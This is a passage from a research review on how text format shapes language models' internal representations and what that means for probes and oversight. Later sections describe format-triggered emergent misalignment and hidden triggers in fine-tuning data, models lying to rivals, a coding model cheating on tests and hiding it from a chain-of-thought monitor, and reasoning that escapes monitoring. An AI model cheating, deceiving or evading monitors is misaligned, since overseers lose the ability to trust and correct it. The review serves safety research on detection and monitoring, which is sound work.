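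| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, so the activations seem to contain more than a list of commands. With left and right swapped, the linear probe did 5.9 points worse, but the two-layer probe did only 1.7 points worse, which suggests that the more powerful probe could do more of the computation itself.

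The larger drop in the last column is harder to interpret. With the real meanings, the two marker commands neither turn nor move the robot. After the reassignment, all five commands turn or move it, so a probe has more to track and might do worse even with a perfect list of commands. Swapping left and right is the fairer test, but the text also shows the robot's real final position. If the activations carry that information forward, it would help a probe for the real meanings more than a probe for the swapped ones.

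The method that Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes the probe's labels and leaves the model's activations unchanged. It helps separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned, but it does not show that the model uses its knowledge to choose commands. They also did not train a matching model on English descriptions of the same robot's movements, so the result shows that a model can learn program states from code, but not that code teaches them better than prose.

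### Writing out the values of variables

Jin and Rinard's model had to work out the intermediate states. An *execution trace* writes them into the text by recording the variables after each line of a program runs. It is the closest counterpart in code to a state encoding in chess. Here is a simplified trace of the last three lines of the box program, where two dots mean that a value has not changed:

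```
box_2 = box_2 - {"coin"}    box_1: ..               box_2: {"ring"}
box_1 = box_1 | {"coin"}    box_1: {"key", "coin"}  box_2: ..
box_1 = box_1 - {"key"}     box_1: {"coin"}         box_2: ..
```

Researchers had already trained models to predict how programs execute, as in *TRACED* (2023). *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with execution traces on a much larger scale. The training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace comes after the program's source code, and the model learns to predict the next line to run and the values of the variables.

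Meta measured the effect of the traces with smaller models of 8 billion parameters. The models shared their first 6 trillion tokens of training, then were trained on another trillion with different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting the output of short Python functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at finding an input that would produce a given output rose less, from 45.8% to 51.5%. The gains did not carry over to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where accuracy was 18.6% without the traces and 18.4% with them. Learning to write out the state therefore helped most with predicting outputs, the task closest to a trace.

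A model that has learned to write traces can produce one before it answers and read each intermediate value from its own text, so the higher scores do not show that the models track variables better internally. Traces give the model the state as input and train it to predict the state, as writing the board after every chess move does. Meta did not separate the effect of having the state as input from the effect of being trained to predict it.

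In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined what this format makes easier, using programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. The limit that Merrill and colleagues proved for fixed-depth transformers concerns this kind of problem. The Code World Model writes the values after every step, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because it wrote the wrong next line of the program, which made the later steps wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, so it could make each single update reliably when the last state was in the text.

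Written states do not always help transformers this much. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers trained on records of Python sessions failed to learn to track the state even when the text frequently included the values of variables. Some recurrent networks learned to do so from only occasional values. The Code World Model may have done better than these transformers because it is far larger and, in Rahmani's test, received the right command at every step.

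Traces are also long. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, 4.1% of the Code World Model's traces ran past a limit of 8,000 tokens before reaching an answer. Simple loops can cause this, because the trace records the variables on every pass.

Writing out the state also does not help much if the model has trouble reading it. On a benchmark of short functions, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding those caused by a trace running too long. Rahmani then tested nested functions. With five functions nested, the model was always right on numbers, lists and other non-string data, but right only 25% of the time on strings. It averaged 95.3% on the string functions one at a time. If errors were independent, that would predict about 79% for five in a row, so independent errors alone do not explain the 25%.

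Rahmani blames the tokenizer. The characters `-.` form one token on their own, but the tokenizer groups them differently in the string `a-.-.b`, so a model asked to split the string at `-.` cannot find a matching token. Merged tokens caused similar trouble with FEN, but Rahmani did not test this explanation by retraining the model with another tokenizer. Functions can also make strings longer by adding characters, which could make the later steps harder.

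Meta's data includes the same program runs as structured records and as English prose, which is close to the missing comparison of code with prose. Another language model rewrote the traces of 75 million functions as step-by-step explanations, and Meta discarded the explanations that reached the wrong final output. The explanations can still skip repetitive steps and add remarks about what the code is for. Meta's experiments with the smaller models did not compare the two versions. Training one model on each version, with the same steps included, and then probing both models for the values of the variables would test the effect of format much more directly than replacing web pages with code.

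## Tests of trained models when only the format changes

Most language models in use were trained on many formats, including prose in several languages, program code and chess notation. Researchers can test how format affects such a model by giving it the same content in two formats and comparing its answers or activations. Because the model stays the same, a consistent difference must come from the input, but these tests can't show which part of training led the model to respond differently.

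### The same string in different tokens

The smallest change of format is *retokenization*, which keeps every character the same but splits the text into different tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a string in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. If `revolution` is a token, for example, the pieces `re`, `v`, `ol` and `ution` may also be tokens. The model receives token numbers rather than letters, so its input doesn't show that the two sequences spell the same word.

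Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested how far a model comes to treat the versions alike. They took saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in pretraining and gave them programming problems with standard and randomly altered tokens. For each layer $\ell$, they compared the vector at the last token of the prompt:

$$x_\ell^\mu = h_\ell^\mu - h_\ell^0$$

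Here $h_\ell^0$ comes from the standard tokens and $h_\ell^\mu$ from altered version $\mu$. The length of the average displacement measures the shift shared by the altered versions, and the variance measures how much they differ from one another.

Both shrank considerably during pretraining, though neither reached zero. In the last layer, however, the average displacement grew. Part of that growth may be a change of scale, because this model's last layer differs from the previous one only by a normalization step. Typos produced a similar pattern, so the model may have learned to tolerate damaged input in general rather than learned which tokens spell the same word.

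The remaining differences affect the output. Jain and colleagues found that models solved some programming problems only when the prompt had non-standard tokens, though these tokens made success less likely on average. Success with non-standard tokens rose during pretraining and jumped after instruction training, as did success with standard tokens.

Training on text split into tokens in varied ways makes models more robust. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that splitting text at random reduced accuracy by 29.8% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on standard tokens. After fine-tuning on randomly split text, accuracy stayed almost constant even when the test text had four times the usual number of tokens, and accuracy on standard tokens did not suffer. Rewording the biographies had a similar effect in Allen-Zhu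 and Li's work. Steger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on random splits makes internal representations less sensitive to them, but the results here are for accuracy.

Many of the tests were word games, such as counting the letters in a word, which depend unusually heavily on how the word is split. With ten solved examples in the prompt, splitting the question this finely lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 11.5 points on the word games but by only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general benchmarks.

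In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) looked for cases where a model fails to treat two token sequences as the same word. They put brackets around some words in news articles and instructed open models from four families to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the original word again with different tokens, such as `un`, `bel` and `ievable` for "unbelievable". Models of every size made these *phantom edits*.

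Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a new token sequence for a new word. When the researchers blocked the alternative tokens, the models often produced a real replacement. But a model that can't repeat a word will usually write a different one, so this is weak evidence for their conclusion. The brackets could also explain some cases, because many words have one token after a space and another after a bracket. A model that ignored the instruction and copied the word could still change its token.

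### Chess positions in FEN and in prose

Hu and colleagues gave models each chess position in FEN and in equivalent prose, which present the same facts in almost entirely different tokens. The table gives the average difference between each model's two evaluations of a position. For comparison, the last column gives the average difference between the model's evaluation of the FEN and Stockfish's. Both averages are in hundredths of a pawn and leave out positions that the model did not score or scored as a forced mate.

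| Model | FEN against prose | FEN against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 36 | 130 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 112 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 114 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 121 | 189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 200 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 476 | 533 |

Hu and colleagues compared only the FEN evaluations with Stockfish, so the figures show how much the formats disagree but not which gave better results. For every model except Gemini, the evaluations from the two formats agreed with each other more than the FEN evaluations agreed with Stockfish's. The models therefore seem to make many of the same mistakes in both formats, as one would expect if they turn both into a common representation. However, the positions come from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of a game, when neither side is usually far ahead, so a model that always reported a small advantage would also look consistent.

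The same models did much worse when the notation stayed the same but the pieces stood in unusual places. Hu and colleagues rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves the value of the position unchanged. For every model, the evaluations of the original and rotated boards were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. Across the six models, refusals to evaluate a position rose from 355 before the rotation to 1,367 after it. Of these refusals, 818 included the false claim that one side had more than one king.

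The models were apparently misreading the FEN. Wen and colleagues point out that models have almost certainly seen standard chess notations in training. But White's king was on one of the two far ranks in 444 of the 500 rotated positions, which is rare in real games, and the familiar notation did not help much with such unusual strings. The rotated boards also came from random play with the pawns removed, so the two tests differ in more than the transformation.

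Turning a move list into a board is harder. Small transformers can learn to do it, but the general-purpose models in the reinforcement learning study could not update a FEN string after even a few moves. Larger models can at least read a board in the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Doubao model accurately identified the pieces in FEN strings, though their play still had much room for improvement.

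*LLM CHESS* (2025) varied how the prompt shows the board during games. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with a board of ordinary letters than with one of Unicode chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN, while Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with all three. Adding a list of earlier moves to the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 3.4% and reduced its blunders by 9.6%. The list adds almost no facts that matter for the next move, so o4-mini may have used it to read the board more reliably.

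### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a language model converts different kinds of input into a shared representation in its middle layers, then converts the result into the required format in its last layers. Unlike the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is about separate models developing similar representations, this hypothesis is about representations within a single model.

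Their basic test takes two texts $x$ and $x'$ with the same meaning in different formats, and an unrelated text $u$ in the same format as $x'$. It then checks whether

$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(x')) > \mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(u))$$

This held for English and Chinese translations in four models, most clearly in the middle layers, and also for arithmetic. The vector for `5+3` was closer to the vector for "five plus three" than to those for other sums, which could merely reflect the similarity between digits and number words. But the `5+3` vector was also closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value.

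Wu and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to find the token closest to that layer's vector. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. When Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, read English text, the Chinese translation was likewise more probable than the English word. In Python, the vector after a comma in a list was closer in the middle layers to the word "and" than to the actual next token. Before a function argument, the vector was closer to the argument's role, such as "end" in `range(start, end)`, than to the value in the program.

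The interventions test whether the model uses this shared space:

- **Languages.** Adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" to Llama 3's activations changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using words from those languages.
- **Arithmetic.** Llama models completing `4=1+` normally write `3`. Adding the difference between "two" and "three", taken from English sentences, made them write `2` and then `+1`, which keeps the sum correct. With the best settings, this worked in more than 90% of cases.
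- **Code.** Adding the difference between the words "start" and "end" made Llama 2 write `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases.

The extra `+1` is the most persuasive detail, because the model continued the calculation from the changed number. An edit that only raised the probability of the token `2` would not explain why the model corrected the sum.

Later work on languages mostly supports this account. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 language-specific features among about two million in a small Llama model. These were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) switched off parts of models and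 compared their activations with recordings of people's brains. It found a large shared core with smaller adjustments for each language, and more overlap between English and French than between either and Chinese.

### Where the sharing stops

Representations that are shared across languages are not always shared across other changes of format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models example pairs for a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and a new word to pair in the same way. They used seven relations, each in three formats: a list in English, a list involving another language, and multiple-choice questions.

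A *function vector* for a relation is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. Earlier research had often treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself, but one study found that the vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in unrelated directions. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), had found that function vectors clustered by relation across two languages, but that those from multiple-choice prompts clustered together whatever their relation.

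Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs grouped the prompts by relation in every format, and combined these into *concept vectors*. In all four models, the top five heads of one kind did not overlap with the top five of the other. The models therefore do represent the relations fairly independently of format, but in different heads from those with the largest effect on the answer.

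In one test, the prompt left it unclear whether the model should give the opposite of "salty" or its French translation. Adding a vector for "opposite" should raise the probability of "sweet", which started at 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose the most in Llama 3.1 70B, and by how many percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
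| English list | sweet, +56 | sweet, +49 |
| French list | su, +31 | sweet, +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | sweet, +35 |

The token `su` is probably the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet", so the function vectors contained the format of the answer as well as the relation. The concept vectors usually had smaller effects, but these depended less on where the vector came from. Opiełka and colleagues had selected the attention heads for stability across these formats, so the steering results are better evidence than the stability itself.

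This is compatible with the semantic hub. A multiple-choice answer starts with a bracket, so the heads that drive the output have to encode the bracket. Baeumel and colleagues similarly found, in their work on output supervision in arithmetic, that what a model represents before answering depends on the format of the answer. Two translations of a sentence differ less in this respect, because the next word usually means the same in both.

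### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones, so they might help detect lying. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this separation depends on wording. They altered statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict.

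Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On simple statements in their original wording, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose, in all four datasets and with both linear and nonlinear probes. They fell just as quickly for benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly.

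Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline can't come from applying an old probe to a new format. They conclude that the model's knowledge is tied to familiar wording. However, a typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and a machine translation can change its meaning. The probes also use only the last token, and truth might be easier to detect at other tokens.

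Models also did worse on altered text when asked directly whether a statement was true, so the problem is not limited to the probes. Among the Llama models, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, had the steepest decline in probe scores, but its direct answers were slightly more robust than those of smaller models. A decline in probe scores is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model's knowledge has declined.

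Translation lowered the probe scores more than its perplexity would predict, which seems to conflict with the semantic hub. But a sentence and its translation can have closer representations than two unrelated sentences just because they share a topic. A truth probe has to separate sentences with nearly the same topic, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". In one test, Wu and colleagues used a similarly fine contrast by matching English sentences to logical formulas, with the names swapped in the wrong formulas. The right formula was still closer to the sentence in most models, but BLOOM did little better than chance.

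### Probes that learn the wrong distinction

A probe can also fail because several things varied together in its training data. For example, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a truth probe trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on some others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more transfer, with probes trained on any one of five types of truth working on the other four, but they did poorly on sycophantic lies. They also did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which makes false statements the expected ones. A probe that had learned to detect whether a statement is expected given the prompt would fail in the same way.

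Deception probes have a similar problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model had been told to be honest or deceptive. The label describes the instruction, and a model told to deceive doesn't always lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where a model told to deceive should give false answers to a rival. The probes did not consistently rank the model's lies above its honest answers.

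The same study trained truth probes only on cases where the model helped an ally and answered truthfully. In those cases, the correct answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. When the model lied to a rival, the probes still identified the truth in the middle layers but gave the opposite answer in later layers. A below-chance probe score therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

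*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Layout was the confounding factor, because such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, which also look different. Devbunova trained one probe on this usual kind of data for Llama 3.1 8B, and another on data that included conversational test items and user messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

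| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's output followed the layout in every row. Rewriting the user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

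The results for the second probe are less conclusive than they look. All the conversational test items came from the same collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognize that collection. A message rewritten with four answer options may also no longer count as ordinary use, since a person would probably take it for a test question too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the difference in layout by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and only the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. That probe could still rely on words such as "benchmark".

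### Misbehaviour that depends on the format

Format can also affect whether a model misbehaves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, more often when the test resembled a coding task.

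In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat to study the effect of diluting the insecure code. They then asked the models general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

The models appeared safe without the instruction. Even when 90% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%. With the instruction, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. When only 20% of the data was insecure code, they were 22.3% and 31.2%. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

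In terms of Dalla Riva's theorem, distinguishing the formats is useful for a model trained on such a mixture, because insecure answers follow coding prompts and helpful answers follow chat prompts. Without chat data, the training set lacks this contrast, which may be why models trained only on insecure code misbehave more widely.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the Python instruction and almost none without it. Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that some misbehaviour remained.

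The Python instruction includes a placeholder for complete code, so it changes the apparent task as well as the format. An earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues build on isolates the effect of format better. Its training data contained 90 questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, each with an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The other 3,000 examples were harmless and lacked this instruction. The trained model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question included the instruction.

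A topic can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. So format is one of many cues that can trigger misaligned behaviour, and a safety test that uses a single format can miss it.

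### Why a shared space does not guarantee a transferable probe

The evidence for a shared space and the failures of probes are compatible. As a simplified model, suppose that a text with content $c$ in format $f$ produces the vector

$$h = a_f + B_f \, c$$

where $a_f$ is an offset that depends only on the format, and $B_f$ determines which directions represent the content. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives the score

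$$w^\top h = w^\top a_f + w^\top B_f \, c$$

The hub experiments provide little evidence about the offset. Their similarity test compares two candidates in the same format, so both have the same $a_f$. Steering with the difference between two English words cancels the offset completely. The successful interventions therefore show that $B_f$ is similar across formats for facts such as sentiment and small numbers. A probe's score also depends on $a_f$, and the probe may target a fact for which $B_f$ is less similar.

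A change in the offset moves every score by the same amount. The probe still ranks the texts correctly, but an alarm with a fixed threshold might go off for all of them or for none. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on plain statements also worked on statements in a chat format, with an AUC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. Probes trained on the chat format reached about 0.98. This is good evidence that a truth direction can still work when the format changes. But AUC measures only the ranking, so an overseer might still need a new threshold for the new format.

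If $B_f$ changes, the ranking can fail too. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared the directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts across several prompt formats in three models. Directions related to register, such as formality, changed with the format, while those for subject matter and emotion stayed stable. A probe for a dangerous subject therefore seems more likely to transfer between formats than one that partly detects tone. Ten dimensions accounted for 71–75% of the total size of the changes, so it might be possible to estimate a correction from a few concepts and apply it to others.

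Even if $B_f$ is identical in both formats, a probe can fail when the format predicts the label in its training data. The probe can then separate benchmark questions from user messages most easily by using the difference between the two formats' offsets, as Devbunova's standard probe apparently did. Training the probe on examples of both labels in both formats removes this shortcut.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing both the original probe and one retrained for the new condition each time the condition changes. Comparing them can show whether the original probe no longer fits or the fact has become harder to read, as in Haller and colleagues' altered statements. But retraining requires labelled examples in the new format, and an overseer looking for deception may have no confirmed lies to train on.

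## Formats designed to make safety-relevant state readable

An overseer who reads a model's activations usually has to work with whatever representations training produced. Developers could instead write the training text so that the facts an overseer needs are easier to read from the activations. One such fact is whether an AI agent is authorised to do what it is doing. Suppose an agent has permission to edit a file, and the owner later withdraws that permission. If the agent edits the file again, the command looks the same as before, and only the earlier record shows that the edit is unauthorised.

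Few published experiments test this proposal directly. Toshniwal and colleagues nearly made the same proposal at the end of their chess paper, where they suggested that tokens like their piece letters could help diagnose what a model understands. Other researchers have since added safety labels to training text, but mainly to change models' behavior.

### State tokens in prose

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, tried state tokens on English text. The first experiment used Alchemy, a dataset about beakers of coloured liquid. A model reads each beaker's initial contents and some sentences about what happens to the beakers, then predicts the next sentence. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already found that linear probes could recover some of the beakers' contents from models trained this way.

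Toshniwal fine-tuned the language model BART to predict the next sentence, and also trained it to write out the current contents of the beakers, in two versions. One version did this as a separate task, after a special state token. The other sometimes had to do it just before predicting the next sentence. A tester can give either model the state token and read its answer.

| Training | Single beakers right (%) | All beakers right (%) | Next sentence possible (%) |
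|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence only | 75.0 | 7.6 | 48 |
| Contents as a separate task | 92.2 | 57.8 | 70 |
| Contents sometimes before the next sentence | 90.1 | 49.3 | 74 |

In the first two columns of results, the figures for the ordinary model come from the earlier study's linear probes, and the others come from what the models wrote after the state token. The comparison shows that a tester can learn the contents more reliably by asking a model trained to report them, but not that a probe would find the contents more easily in that model's activations.

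The last column shows how often, in 100 test cases, the model's preferred next sentence described something that could happen. Choosing at random would score about 46%, and the ordinary model did little better, even though probes could decode much of the state. The model that learned to report the contents as a separate task scored 70% without having them in its input. This suggests that learning to report the state also helped the model use it.

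A later paper, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that Llama 3.1 70B gathers information about a particular box only after a question names it, rather than keeping the contents of all the boxes in its activations at the end of a text. A state token could also help, then, by serving as such a question and giving an overseer a fixed place to look.

Toshniwal's second experiment used labels that are not always right. No program can determine with certainty whom "she" refers to in a novel, so Toshniwal used another model's predictions and added them to the training text in brackets. After fine-tuning on this text, GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word of test passages, which had no brackets, 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% after fine-tuning without the brackets. The gain is small, but it shows that imperfect labels can still be useful.

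Intentions are harder to label than authorisation, because a program can check each action against a record of permissions, but nobody can look up whether a model means to deceive. A label based on the model's instructions or behaviour may teach it to report those instead of its intentions, much as deception probes can learn to detect an instruction to deceive. State tokens are therefore more promising for facts about a model's situation than for its goals. They could still provide indirect evidence about goals, for example if a model marks an action as unauthorised and then takes it anyway.

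### Tokens that flag harmful text

The closest thing to this proposal in pretraining is the harmfulness tag that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used in *Safety Pretraining*. They used classifiers to find unsafe passages in the training data and inserted a special token at random positions in each one, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained the tag. They hoped this would lead the model to represent safe and unsafe text differently.

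The tag also helps control what the model writes. At each step, a search algorithm compares several possible continuations by the probability the model assigns to the tag after each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. An overseer could use the same probability as a warning.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text. It fell to 20.0% when the pretraining data included rewritten versions of unsafe text, refusals and moral lessons, and to about 8% when the data also included the tag. Using the tag only in later fine-tuning gave much less lasting protection.

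Removing all the unsafe text gave a worse rate, 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In terms of Dalla Riva's theorem, a model trained only on safe text gains nothing from distinguishing it from unsafe text. This favours labelling unsafe text over deleting it. But all these figures measure behaviour. To find out whether the tag made harmfulness easier to read from the model's representations, one would have to train the same probe on models trained with and without the tag.

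In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to predict a "red flag" token during harmful answers so that an overseer could detect them. The overseer can raise an alarm when the token's probability reaches a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model, without waiting for the model to write it. Each training example contained a single question and answer, but the flag also worked in longer conversations. Its probability stayed low while the conversation was harmless and rose sharply when harmful content appeared.

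Another objection is that a model may write a state token without using it. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, trained the models to continue the answer after the red flag as if it were not there, so that adding the flag would not change their other abilities. A model can therefore write the flag and still continue the harmful answer.

An alarm may work even if the state it reads doesn't affect the model's behavior. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that probes could read the facts it studied almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps, but steering the model along the probes' directions had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 cases. It concludes that its results support using probes as sensors but not as controls. However, an agent's overseer usually wants to know which facts the agent is acting on. If a state token doesn't affect the agent's decisions, it can be correct while the agent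 acts on a mistaken belief about its permissions.

One of Xhonneux and colleagues' training methods might help with this. About half the time, they hid the prompt and the earlier part of the answer when the model predicted the text after the flag. The model could then predict that text well only by storing the relevant information at the flag. They did not measure how much the hiding contributed to their results. Training for an agent could similarly hide the record of permissions when the agent predicts the text after a state token, so that it has to rely on the token to choose its next action.

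### Reports after the answer

After finishing a task, a model can also write a separate report, sometimes called a confession, on whether it broke any rules or failed at any part of the work. A developer can reward the report's honesty separately from success at the task, so that reporting a failure doesn't reduce the model's reward. This still requires cases where the developer knows whether the report is accurate.

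Training can also undo a model's habit of reporting its own failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that this disclosure was unstable under reinforcement learning in a controlled setting, but did not estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

Models are poor at describing their own behaviour in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or misuse a tool, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine tests. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, and the improvement did not transfer broadly.

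*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them misaligned, and these descriptions moved back towards normal after corrective training. The effect was clear for models trained on bad trivia answers and weaker for those trained on bad code. This finding is compatible with the previous one, since a model's self-descriptions may reflect a large change in its character without accurately predicting how often it will do a particular thing.

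A confession should be easier than either task because it concerns something the model has just done, and the record is usually still in its context. But the output may still leave out what the model represents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studied guard models, which judge whether another AI's behaviour is safe. Their verdicts distinguished poorly between safe and unsafe tool use, although the difference was readable in their activations. An overseer may therefore learn more about an agent's actions from a probe than from a report.

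### Written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An overseer can read it without special tokens or probes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Some kinds of training might make the reasoning less informative, and models that reason in vectors instead of words would leave overseers less to read.

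In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed two scores for written reasoning, one for whether a person can follow it and one for whether it contains everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time scored highly on both. Emmons and colleagues caution that the scores describe how models reason by default and can't replace tests with models that try to evade oversight.

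Newer models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Training can push the other way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about what they do next. They sample several pairs of reasoning $z$ and output $o$ for the same prompt $x$, and give pair $i$ the reward

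$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, $n$ is the number of pairs and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the other samples. Suppose there are two samples and the first output is "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log 1.8, or about 0.59. If both probabilities are 0.5, the reasoning says nothing about the answer and the reward is zero.

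A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a second term that penalizes the model when the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning change. They also concentrate training on the least informative samples. The method needs no labels for bad behaviour, which avoids part of the problem with intentions.

One experiment started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. The new training reduced cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% of cases. It also raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Rewarding the model only for longer reasoning raised the share caught to just 3.9%.

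In another test, Anwar and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning about potentially harmful requests and used either the text or the activations to predict whether its final answer would be safe. The text monitor is a Qwen model that reads the reasoning, and the probe is a linear classifier that uses the activations. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for safe and unsafe answers, so guessing scores 50%.

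| Requests from | Text monitor, before → after | Probe, before → after | Probe after a reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 | 67.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 | 72.6 |
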